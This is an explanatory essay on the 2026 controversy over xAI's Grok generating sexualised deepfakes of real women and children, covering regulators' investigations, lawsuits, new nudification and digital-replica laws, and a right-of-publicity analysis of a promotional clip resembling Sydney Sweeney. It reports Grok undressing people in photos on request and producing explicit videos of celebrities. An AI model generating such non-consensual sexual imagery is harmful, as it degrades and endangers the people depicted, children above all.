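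*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes CCDH's figure as "at least" 23,000 child sexual abuse images. But CCDH scaled that figure up from only about 100 pictures, or 0.5% of its sample. Random variation alone would give a plausible range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000 images over 11 days, and even the low end is appalling. That range doesn't allow for mistakes in judging age, and some pictures of children in swimwear may also fall short of the legal definition of abuse material.

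Bloomberg also reported that Grok produced 84 times as many pictures an hour as the five leading deepfake websites combined, which implies that those sites together produced about 80 an hour. This difference helps explain the alarm, since undressing software had existed for years but Musk's company had attached it to a large social network.

The totals for X exclude content made in the separate Grok app and on its website. Wired reported on 7 January that this material was far more graphic and included videos of female celebrities in sexual acts. AI Forensics examined the 800 pieces it had managed to recover and judged that almost 10% showed realistic, very young-looking people in sexual activity. The 800 pieces were not a random sample, so the percentage is not a reliable estimate for the app as a whole.

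### Restrictions that came in stages

On 9 January, xAI stopped Grok's account on X from making pictures for users without a paid subscription. Non-paying users could still alter photographs elsewhere on X and in the separate app, so the change mainly reduced the number of pictures posted as public replies. It also turned a practice that ministers in several countries were calling unlawful into a paid feature.

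On 14 January, X announced a ban on editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. CBS News found on 26 January that verified X users and people using the app or website could still do so. The safeguards that had led Malaysia and the Philippines to restore access were therefore incomplete at best. Musk shared the clip of Sweeney two days after the CBS News report.

By 19 March, xAI had limited Grok Imagine to paying subscribers on both the app and the website. Payment makes users easier to trace and probably deters some of them. But it doesn't restrict what subscribers can make, and the journalist who tested the tool on Swift in August used the paid version.

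Wired reported on 11 June that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women. IBTimes UK, summarising the investigation, contrasted this with xAI's earlier promises to improve. Some of the videos could have dated from before the restrictions, so their presence doesn't prove that Grok was still generating them. But an old video harms the woman in it as much as a new one, and xAI could have removed it without improving its model.

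Understaffing may explain some of these failures. Internal documents described by The Washington Post suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle compares this with an outside estimate of 83.5 million monthly users at the end of the year. The comparison is a little unfair, because X had other moderators and most of Grok's users never made pictures. Even so, two or three people could hardly have tested a new video generator thoroughly while handling everything else the chatbot did.

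### What Musk and his companies said

Musk at first treated the matter lightly. On 2 January, he wrote that he "couldn't stop laughing" about a picture Grok had made of a toaster in a bikini. Dupré describes him as laughing at the "nudified images," which is harsher than this example supports, because the toaster picture hurt nobody. But he was joking about a craze that was already humiliating real women. He also praised X's user growth during the same period.

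Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, said on 9 January that all options, including a ban on X, were under consideration. Musk replied the next day that Starmer's government wanted "any excuse for censorship." Journalists who asked xAI for comment received an automatic message reading "Legacy Media Lies."

On 14 January, Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero." His denial covered only nakedness and only what he knew about, whereas much of the criticism concerned children in bikinis or transparent clothes. He had reason to check, because Wired had published AI Forensics' findings about the app a week earlier.

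X's official position was that it removed illegal material, suspended accounts and worked with the police. It warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This put the responsibility on users and did not explain why the company's software had carried out their requests.

By November, the company sounded much more serious. SpaceXSI, as xAI now calls itself, described sexual content involving minors as "abhorrent" and said that explicit images of real people made without their consent had no place on X or in Grok. *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) quotes the company's statement, which blamed people who had deliberately broken its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards," and said the company had promptly tightened its protections.

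That account fits some of the evidence badly. The journalist at The Verge didn't circumvent anything, and the users who flooded X in January made their requests in plain language. The statement is more convincing about explicit images of children, which Grok Imagine refused to make in The Verge's tests.

### Investigations up to December 2026

Regulators opened cases within weeks, but most have not published a conclusion.

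| Authority | Start | Latest known position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Commission | 26 January | Undecided on 3 December |
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | 12 January | Open; narrowed on 14 October, with no findings |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | 3 February | No published outcome found |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | February | No published outcome found |
| Paris prosecutors | Ministers' complaint on 2 January | Continuing in April, after Musk missed a hearing |
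| California's attorney general | 14 January | No published outcome found |
| Canada's Privacy Commissioner | Not established | Found in June that Grok had broken privacy law |

The Commission is working under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child abuse material on X as a "low risk item."

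X might argue that Grok is a separate product and so doesn't belong in those reports. Vergnolle replies that Grok is either part of X or closely enough related to it that the law required an assessment. This seems right for the January pictures, since people requested them on X and Grok posted them there, but it is less clear for the separate app. The Commission has not yet ruled on this, and Vergnolle notes that the US government is pressing Europe to enforce the Act less strictly.

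Ofcom's authority is similarly limited. On 3 February it decided that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The British case therefore covers X, which must protect people from illegal material posted by users, but not Grok's app. Ofcom also announced an audit for February and March, in which its staff would use X and Grok through accounts it controlled.

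Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case has moved slowly. Ofcom found that some pornography on X was visible to account holders who hadn't proved they were adults, and X fixed this when told. In October, Ofcom set aside the parts of the case about children seeing harmful material to concentrate on illegal content such as intimate images and child abuse material. If Ofcom finds enough evidence, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before it decides. It can then fine X up to £18 million or 10% of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom has promised another update before the end of the year.

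X has its European headquarters in Ireland, where the Data Protection Commission is examining whether the company followed European rules on handling personal data, including the duty to assess serious risks in advance. The Irish police had 200 investigations into pictures made with Grok by mid-January and 244 by early March. About half of the 244 concerned child sexual abuse material.

French prosecutors were already conducting a criminal investigation of X over its algorithms and data extraction when they added sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial to the case. They searched X's Paris offices on 3 February with help from Europol, the EU's police agency, and summoned Musk to a hearing on 20 April. He didn't attend, and the prosecutors said his absence would not stop the investigation. Le Monde reported in March that prosecutors suspected him of encouraging the deepfake controversy to raise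 X's value. That motive would be hard to prove, because his posts about the pictures are also consistent with him finding them funny.

Canada's Privacy Commissioner is the only authority in the table known to have reached a finding. The commissioner announced on 11 June that Grok's image generation had violated Canadian privacy law. The same day, Wired published its report about deepfakes still on Grok.

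California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into whether xAI had broken state law. Officials in other states have since sued the company.

### Who is responsible for a picture Grok makes

The lawsuits concern whether the person who requests a picture or the company whose software makes it is at fault. St. Clair sued xAI in New York on 15 January. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in California in March, after a Grok user turned pictures of them into sexual images. Dupré reports that one teenager's photographs came from a school yearbook and a homecoming event. The teenagers want damages and a court order stopping Grok from producing such pictures.

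The British MP Jess Asato sued in June for misuse of private information over fake sexualised images of her. In another case, which The Guardian reported in September, xAI is accused of training its model on child abuse material. If true, that would be a much more serious fault than weak filtering.

Governments have mostly relied on consumer protection law. Baltimore did so in March, and Oregon and Virginia followed on 23 November. According to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), both states' attorneys general, who are Democrats, argue that Musk's companies harmed consumers by avoiding safeguards when they designed and launched Grok. Oregon also alleges that the companies misrepresented Grok's safety and failed to disclose known risks. Virginia alleges that they saw a market opportunity in sexual deepfakes.

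The states can argue a case about what the companies told their customers without establishing whether Grok or a user was the legal author of each picture. But they must show that the companies' statements were misleading, and showing that the pictures were harmful doesn't prove that.

"Spicy" mode is probably the best evidence that xAI deliberately made Grok permissive, because the company advertised it. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, says the lack of safety measures was "considered a feature, not a bug." But the mode doesn't prove that xAI wanted people to digitally undress strangers or children. A company can lawfully sell a tool for adult fiction, and the legal problem begins when it fails to keep real people out of the results.

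xAI has tried to establish the opposite principle in court. In July, it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes this as the company's first case of its kind. A victory would not necessarily help xAI much elsewhere, because a court could hold the user responsible for making a picture and the company responsible for selling a tool without proper safeguards.

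### Why laws on intimate images do not reach the Sweeney clip

The main US federal law on this subject, the Take It Down Act of 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission enforce the Act. It does not give victims a new right to sue, so people such as St. Clair must base their lawsuits on other laws.

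An image counts as intimate under the Act if it shows uncovered genitals, a bare female nipple or certain other exposed body parts, or sexually explicit conduct. The video of Swift would probably qualify if someone published it without the censor bar that The Verge added. Many of the bikini pictures from January probably would not, although they caused much of the outrage.

The European Union has instead regulated the tools. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced that the EU's ban on "nudification" systems began to apply on 2 December 2026. Michael McNamara, one of the members of the European Parliament who led work on the ban, said that victims previously had to seek a remedy after finding a picture, and that the ban would stop the pictures "at source."

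The explanatory text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes two kinds of forbidden system. The first is software intended to make child abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The second is software that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. Grok Imagine would fit the second description if its filters were inadequate. After January, xAI could hardly argue that misuse was unforeseeable.

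The company's safeguards must match the state of the art and either prevent such pictures or sufficiently reduce their likelihood, and it must respond when people find ways around them. Possible measures mentioned in the text include filtering the training data, refusing requests and checking finished pictures. National authorities can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026).

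The ban covers only realistic depictions of exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and it expressly excludes partly nude pictures in which those parts are covered. It therefore doesn't apply to ordinary bikini pictures like the many posted on X in January, although it might apply to ones with exposed buttocks or transparent fabric. Canadian MPs addressed the same gap in spring 2026 by amending a criminal law bill to include "nearly nude" images. They rejected a proposal to also cover sexualised or humiliating pictures, such as those with added blood or bruises.

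Lawmakers have a good reason to limit these laws to exposure: they can define nudity fairly precisely, while a crime of making "humiliating" pictures could cover satire and political cartoons. But this limit may leave a woman with no remedy under these laws for a picture plainly meant to degrade her.

The Sweeney clip is much further from what the European ban prohibits. It falls outside the ban because it isn't intimate. Nobody undresses in it, and the woman's glance down the man's body isn't sexually explicit conduct. The spaceship would make no difference, because the ban applies whether or not the setting is realistic, and it can cover a depiction even if the voice doesn't match the real person's. Britain's offence of using AI to create intimate images without consent, which the government moved to bring into force in January, also doesn't cover the clip, for the same reason.

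Privacy and data protection laws can also cover images without nudity. Under European law, for example, a photograph of a clothed person can be personal data. The Irish inquiry includes general questions about whether X had a lawful basis for using people's data, so a decision could in principle affect how Grok handles ordinary likenesses too. But sexual deepfakes prompted the inquiry, and no regulator is known to have examined the clip of Sweeney.

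## US law on using a person's likeness to promote a product

If Sweeney sued over the January clip, her best argument would probably be that Musk used her face in an advertisement without her permission. Many US states recognise a *right of publicity*, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity, but there is no general federal right, so the rules vary by state. California is a useful example because many of the leading cases come from there, although a judge might apply another state's law if Sweeney lives elsewhere. No court is known to have considered the clip, so how the rules apply to it is open to argument.

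### California's statute and its common law

California has two versions of the right of publicity, as the Digital Media Law Project's *California Right of Publicity Law* explains. The legislature first enacted one in 1971, according to FindLaw's *Practitioner's Guide to California Right of Publicity Law*. The other comes from *common law*, the rules that courts build up from case to case.

California Civil Code section 3344 applies to anyone who "knowingly uses another's name, voice, signature, photograph, or likeness" without prior consent, either on products or to advertise or sell something. The plaintiff must also show that the use injured her. If the defendant used a photograph, a viewer must reasonably be able to identify the plaintiff in it with the naked eye.

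A successful plaintiff receives $750 or her actual losses, whichever is greater, plus any profits the defendant made from the use. To establish those profits, she only has to prove the gross revenue, and the defendant must prove any deductible expenses. The court can also award punitive damages and order the defendant to take the material down within two business days. The losing side pays the winner's legal fees.

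The common-law claim has four elements, which a California appeals court set out in 1983 in a case brought by Clint Eastwood. The defendant must have used the plaintiff's identity, gained an advantage from her name or likeness, lacked her consent and injured her as a result. The court also noted that an honest mistake is no defence.

| | Section 3344 | Common-law right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it covers | Name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness | Identity, which can include other ways of evoking a person |
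| Must the defendant have known? | Yes | No |
| Purpose of the use | Products, advertising or selling | Any advantage, commercial or not |
| Imitated voice | Not covered | Covered if the voice is distinctive and well known and the imitation is deliberate |
| Minimum award | $750 | None |

California has a separate statute on the publicity rights of dead people. According to the Right of Publicity Roadmap, a guide to state laws, the legislature revised it in 2025 to deal with digital replicas. Sweeney can't use it because she is alive, so she would have to rely on rules that lawmakers and judges wrote before video generators existed.

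### An imitated singer and a robot in a wig

In 1985, Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial. Her manager refused, so the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The agency had permission to use the song, and the commercial did not use Midler's name or picture.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided *Midler v. Ford* in 1988. It rejected Bette Midler's claim under section 3344 because the voice in the commercial belonged to someone else and "likeness" meant a visual image. But it let her common-law claim proceed because Ford's advertising agency had deliberately imitated her distinctive and famous voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded her $400,000.

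Samsung's advertising agency evoked Vanna White, host of the television game show *Wheel of Fortune*, without showing her. Its magazine advertisement for video recorders showed a robot in a blond wig, gown and jewellery beside the show's letter board. In the caption, the agency joked that the show would still be running in 2012. Unlike the other celebrities in the series, White had not agreed to the advertisement and was not paid.

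In *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc.* (1992), Judge Goodwin agreed with Samsung that a robot with mechanical features was not White's "likeness" under section 3344. But he let her common-law claim go to a jury, because an advertiser can exploit someone's identity without showing a name or a face. He gave the example of an advertisement with a bald robot in a red basketball uniform with the number 23, dunking one-handed with its tongue out, which any sports fan would know was about Michael Jordan. He argued that if the law listed nine forbidden ways of using an identity, a clever advertiser would find a tenth.

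A jury awarded White $403,000, but the ruling that allowed her claim has always had critics. Judge Alarcón, who dissented in part, found no California court that had allowed such a claim when the defendant had not used the plaintiff's name or likeness. In 1993, Judge Alex Kozinski objected that the ruling gave celebrities control over anything that reminded the public of them. The textbook *Trademark Law* (Beebe, 2016) includes an opinion from each side of the case.

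Musk could argue that the woman in the spaceship in the January clip doesn't depict a real person, since Grok generated her face and the published prompt didn't name Sweeney. A computer-generated person may not count as anyone's "likeness." Even if a judge accepted that argument under the statute, White's case suggests that Sweeney could still bring a common-law claim over her identity.

Sweeney might not need this second route. Goodwin contrasted Samsung's robot with a mannequin moulded to White's exact features, and a realistic generated face is much more like the mannequin. In 1997, the Ninth Circuit let a jury decide whether animatronic figures in airport bars were likenesses of two actors from the sitcom *Cheers*. A generated face that viewers recognise seems at least as strong a case for likeness.

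But White's case wouldn't help Sweeney if the resemblance proved weak. The wig, gown and letter board identified White, and the robot's face added nothing. In the January clip, only the woman's face suggests Sweeney, because a spaceship and a conversation about software could involve anybody. Kozinski's worry is also more serious here than it was for Samsung's robot, because if a vague resemblance were enough, famous actresses could control the use of faces that only looked a bit like theirs.

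### Applying the rules to the clip

Writers at five outlets recognised Sweeney, which is good evidence that ordinary viewers could too, though a survey would be more persuasive in court. The voice probably adds little to her case. If PinkNews is right that it sounds nothing like hers, she has no claim like Midler's.

The post also seems fairly easy to classify as an advertisement. Nobody is known to have paid for it, but section 3344 covers use "for purposes of advertising or selling" and doesn't require a paid slot. Musk could call it a personal remark about software he likes, since he uses the same account for jokes and politics. But the US Supreme Court has treated an advertising format, a reference to a specific product and an economic motive as signs of commercial speech. The post named Grok and listed two improvements, and Musk stood to gain if more people used it, though the format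 was unusual for an advertisement.

The statute requires that the use be knowing, but the common-law claim does not. Musk almost certainly recognised Sweeney, given how often he had posted about her. He was also in a good position to know whether his company had a private agreement with her, which would end the case.

Harm is harder to measure. The obvious loss is the fee Sweeney would have charged, but courts can also compensate people for distress and damage to their reputation. The singer Tom Waits sued the snack company Frito-Lay for using an imitator of his voice in a commercial. The jury gave him $100,000 for the value of his services, $200,000 for injured feelings and $75,000 for harm to his standing and future publicity value. It added $2 million in punitive damages, and the Ninth Circuit upheld these sums in 1992.

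Musk's earlier jokes about Sweeney's body could make her claim of distress more believable and might persuade a jury that he had acted with contempt for her rights, which would support punitive damages. But unlike Waits, who had publicly refused to do commercials, Sweeney has appeared in several, so a jury might see her loss mainly as an unpaid fee.

Profits would be the most difficult part to prove. No published figure links any sales to the clip. If a hypothetical 1,000 viewers each bought a $30 monthly subscription because of her likeness, gross revenue would be $30,000 in the first month, and xAI would then have to prove its costs. But many viewers could use Grok Imagine for free at the time, and those who subscribed might have done so for the longer videos.

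### Patrascu, Musk, xAI and X

Alex Patrascu, who made the clip, would probably be the hardest of the three main participants to sue successfully. He has no known tie to xAI, so his original post looks more like an artist's demonstration of a new tool than an advertisement. The common-law claim fits him slightly better, because attention alone could count as the advantage he gained. For the statutory claim, Sweeney would have to show that he recognised her, which would be easiest if he had uploaded her photograph.

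The case against Musk is stronger because he could see the likeness when he chose the video, and he added a caption promoting his company's product. Acting for a company wouldn't protect him, because executives are generally liable for wrongs they personally commit. Choosing the video only for its dialogue might reduce punitive damages, but it wouldn't defeat the claim if he knew the woman looked like Sweeney.

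xAI owned the product and therefore had the most to gain. Companies usually answer for what their executives do as part of their work, so a court could treat Musk's post as xAI's advertisement and his knowledge as the company's.

Sweeney could also argue that xAI used her likeness "in" a product by selling a generator that produced her face. This claim would be much weaker under section 3344, which requires knowing use, because xAI may not have known about Patrascu's video before he published it. Even the common-law claim would raise the difficult question of whether a company "uses" the likeness of everyone its software can depict.

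Section 3344 exempts the owners and employees of advertising media, such as newspapers and television stations, unless they knew that the use was unauthorised. The list of media isn't exhaustive, so X might qualify, as it only carried the post. This is normally a good defence, because a newspaper has little idea what a celebrity has agreed to, but X would have trouble claiming that it didn't know. It belonged to the company whose product the post promoted, and the head of that company wrote the post. X has another defence under federal internet law.

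### False endorsement

Sweeney could also sue under section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the main federal trademark law. It forbids commercial uses of names or symbols that are likely to confuse people about who sponsors or approves a product. Courts have long applied it to celebrities, treating their public identities much like brands. She would have to show that an appreciable number of consumers would probably think she endorsed Grok, but not that Musk knew about the resemblance.

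The Ninth Circuit uses eight factors to judge confusion, and Goodwin applied them to the robot. Several would help Sweeney. She is famous, her work in film is closely related to a tool that makes videos, and the woman's face is far more like hers than the robot's was like White's. People also give little thought to whether someone actually endorses an inexpensive app.

Other facts suggest that viewers would not have thought Sweeney had endorsed Grok. None of the coverage quotes anyone who believed she had. Musk's caption made clear that Grok had generated the video, so few viewers would have thought she had performed in it. They could still have thought she had licensed her face, as people did on OpenAI's Sora, but the caption gave them no particular reason to think so.

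Goodwin also emphasised that Samsung had paid the other celebrities in its series, so it was natural to assume it had paid White too. Musk's post wasn't part of such a series, and his habit of joking about Sweeney may have made a business relationship seem less likely. False endorsement therefore looks like a weaker claim than the right of publicity, which applies even when nobody is confused.

### Free expression, parody and chance

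The First Amendment protects films, novels, news and jokes about real people, including ones that make money. California's statute also has an exception for news and public affairs. Musk could argue that he was telling followers about a new technology, or that the clip was a short work of science fiction. But courts give less protection to advertising than to other speech, and the exception for news would have few limits if it covered every product announcement.

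Samsung made a similar argument about parody. Goodwin rejected it because the advertisement's joke about White was secondary to its main message, which was to buy a Samsung video recorder. The January clip has an even weaker claim to be parody, since it doesn't appear to make any joke about Sweeney. It shows a woman pleased to hear about ten-second videos, and any woman could fill that role. A clip mocking Musk's interest in Sweeney would have a much better claim to protection, even if it also used her likeness.

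California courts also protect *transformative* works, in which an artist adds enough creative expression to turn a likeness into something new. The state's supreme court introduced this test in 2001, when it ruled that drawings of the Three Stooges on T-shirts were not transformative. Two years later, it protected comic-book villains based on the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter because the artists had made them half human and half worm.

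A 2011 decision suggests that the spaceship setting doesn't make the Sweeney clip transformative. The band No Doubt sued the makers of *Band Hero*, a video game that let players make realistic versions of the musicians perform in fanciful places, including outer space. A California appeals court held that the setting didn't matter much, because the figures were still exact depictions of the musicians doing what had made them famous. The January clip similarly shows a realistic likeness of an actress acting in a short scene. The game was also sold as entertainment, and an advertisement has a weaker case for the same protection.

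The defence that the resemblance arose by chance could defeat a statutory claim against Patrascu, but it helps Musk less because he shared a finished video. An advertising agency might similarly find a stock photograph of an unknown woman who looked exactly like Sweeney. The agency would not have created the resemblance, but it could still choose the photograph because people would think of Sweeney.

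The older cases don't settle whether an advertiser is liable for a likeness it didn't plan, because Ford's and Samsung's agencies both planned their imitations. Midler's victory depended on deliberate imitation, and Samsung's side had called its robot advertisement the "Vanna White" ad. A judge could limit those decisions to planned imitation, but an advertiser could then generate hundreds of unnamed faces and publish only the one that looked like a star. It seems more sensible to treat the choice to publish as the relevant use, provided the advertiser recognised the person.

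### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally prevents courts from treating websites as the publisher of material that other people provide. It has an exception for intellectual property law, and courts disagree about whether the exception includes state publicity rights.

In 2007, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230's exception for intellectual property covers only federal intellectual property, so Section 230 can block a publicity claim under California law. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, disagreed in 2021. It allowed Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia television presenter, to pursue a claim against Facebook over a dating advertisement that used her photograph, because it considered Pennsylvania's right of publicity a form of intellectual property. Sweeney's claim against X could therefore depend on where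 she sued. A Lanham Act claim would probably avoid the dispute, because federal trademark law falls within the exception.

Musk might invoke Section 230 too, since it protects users as well as companies. In 2006, California's supreme court held that it protected a woman who had reposted someone else's allegedly defamatory article. Musk could say that he only passed on a video Patrascu had made, but he wrote the promotional caption himself. In 2011, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a claim against Facebook for turning users' "likes" into ads, partly because Facebook had helped create the ads. The same reasoning would count against Musk.

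xAI's position is weaker still. Patrascu provided a prompt, but the company's model generated the face, voice and movement. It is difficult to describe all of that as information provided by somebody else. Courts have had little opportunity to decide how Section 230 applies to generated video, so this is a prediction rather than a settled rule.

### Newer laws on digital replicas

Lawmakers have started to write rules specifically for AI-made likenesses. Three of them show how much depends on the wording.

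| Law | Position in early December 2026 | Would it cover the January post? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NO FAKES Act (federal) | A bill, with no report of its passage | No, but it would probably cover a similar post made after it took effect |
| ELVIS Act (Tennessee) | In force since July 2024 | Possibly, if a court applied Tennessee law |
| Synthetic performer rule (New York) | In force since June 2026 | No |

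The ELVIS Act expanded Tennessee's publicity law to cover voices, including simulated ones. It forbids knowingly using someone's likeness in advertising, and also forbids making a likeness available to the public while knowing that the person hasn't authorised it. Musk's post could fit either rule, though Sweeney would first have to show that Tennessee law applied to a dispute with no obvious link to the state. The Act also covers software whose primary purpose is to make unauthorised likenesses. Grok Imagine has many other uses, so this part probably wouldn't apply to xAI.

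New York requires advertisers to disclose that an advertisement contains a "synthetic performer" if they know that it does. The rule took effect more than four months after Musk's post. It still wouldn't cover a similar clip if viewers could recognise the woman as Sweeney, because the definition excludes performers who are recognisable as a specific real performer. Sweeney would have to use New York's older law against using people's pictures in advertising. If viewers couldn't recognise the woman in the clip as a real performer, the disclosure rule would apply, and Musk's caption would arguably have satisfied it.

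The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right over realistic digital replicas of a person's voice or appearance. The May 2026 bill is the proposal's fourth appearance in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June (Donaldson, 2026), but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

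The committee's version of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) closely fits the Sweeney clip. It covers new, highly realistic depictions in which viewers can readily identify someone who didn't perform. It doesn't require a commercial purpose, and labelling the video as AI-made is no defence. Individuals such as Musk and Patrascu would be liable only if they knew that the person hadn't authorised the depiction, or deliberately avoided finding out. They could also escape liability by removing the depiction as soon as feasible after learning that it was unauthorised.

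Under the bill, a "purely coincidental" likeness is a defence only if the real person isn't publicly known or their likeness has no commercial value. Neither is true of Sweeney, so this defence would fail even if Grok had produced her face by accident. However, the bill's separate knowledge requirement would usually protect someone who generates a celebrity's face without noticing.

xAI would have more protection as a toolmaker than as an advertiser. The bill exempts general-purpose generators unless the company designs or markets them mainly to copy specifically identified people without permission. Musk's caption promoted length and sound, not the ability to copy Sweeney. X would become liable for a user's upload only after receiving a proper notice or court order, or deliberately avoiding one. Section 230 wouldn't block these claims, because the bill expressly counts as intellectual property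 law.

Under the bill, an individual would owe at least $5,000 for each unauthorised video, and a company that isn't an online service would owe at least $25,000. The injured person could instead recover their actual losses plus the profits from the video, if that total were greater. The bill could not apply to what Musk did in January, because it covers only conduct after it becomes law.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, opposes the bill. Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*, argues that it would add internet censorship instead of addressing the real privacy harms of AI replicas. This objection has some force, because the bill's takedown system would give a platform that received a complaint a financial reason to remove the video quickly, even if it was satire. Senator Blackburn's office, in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce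 Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, presents a procedure for contesting removals as a protection for free speech. But the person who posted the video would have to sign the challenge in front of a notary, which is a lot of trouble for a ten-second video. The bill's penalty of at least $25,000 for knowingly false complaints should discourage some abuse.

### Lawsuits up to December 2026

Sweeney is not publicly known to have sued over the clip. She probably still has time, because California generally allows two years for publicity claims, which would give her until about the end of January 2028. But a lawsuit would draw more attention to the video and might cost far more than a licence fee, and she would risk having to pay Musk's legal fees.

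Another woman has already sued xAI under California's publicity statute. She posted a clothed photograph of herself on X on 2 January, and Grok published a version showing her in a bikini the next day. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) discusses her class action, which she filed in a federal court in California on 23 January. According to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*, she also accuses the company of defective design, negligence and appropriating her likeness.

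What happened to her is more distressing than what happened to Sweeney, but it fits a publicity claim less well because Grok altered her picture for another user and no one used the result to promote a product. She would probably have to argue that xAI was using people's likenesses in the product itself. If a judge accepted this, the decision could help Sweeney with a claim against xAI as Grok's developer, but Sweeney wouldn't need it to challenge Musk's promotional post.

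Ashley St. Clair's case over sexualised images began in a New York state court (Baldocchi, *Defective by Design*). It had reached federal court by the day Musk posted the Sweeney clip (Nolan, 2026, *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk's ex, is taking on his AI company*).

No US ruling has turned up on an AI-made advertisement showing a celebrity whom the prompt didn't name. The closest decision may be one from 2023 about Reface, an app that put users' faces on pictures and videos of celebrities. Kyland Young, a contestant on the reality show *Big Brother*, argued that the app used his likeness in free, watermarked samples to sell subscriptions. A federal judge in California refused to dismiss his claim under section 3344 and didn't accept, at that early stage, that the face swaps were transformative. But Reface started from real footage of Young and let users search for him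 by name, so his appearance could not have been a coincidence.

In 2025, a federal judge in New York ruled on a suit by two voice actors who said the company Lovo had sold AI copies of their voices. The judge let their claims under New York's publicity and consumer protection laws proceed but dismissed their false endorsement claims under the Lanham Act. The ruling fits the view that state publicity law would help Sweeney more than the Lanham Act, though her fame would give her a stronger endorsement claim than the largely anonymous voice actors had.
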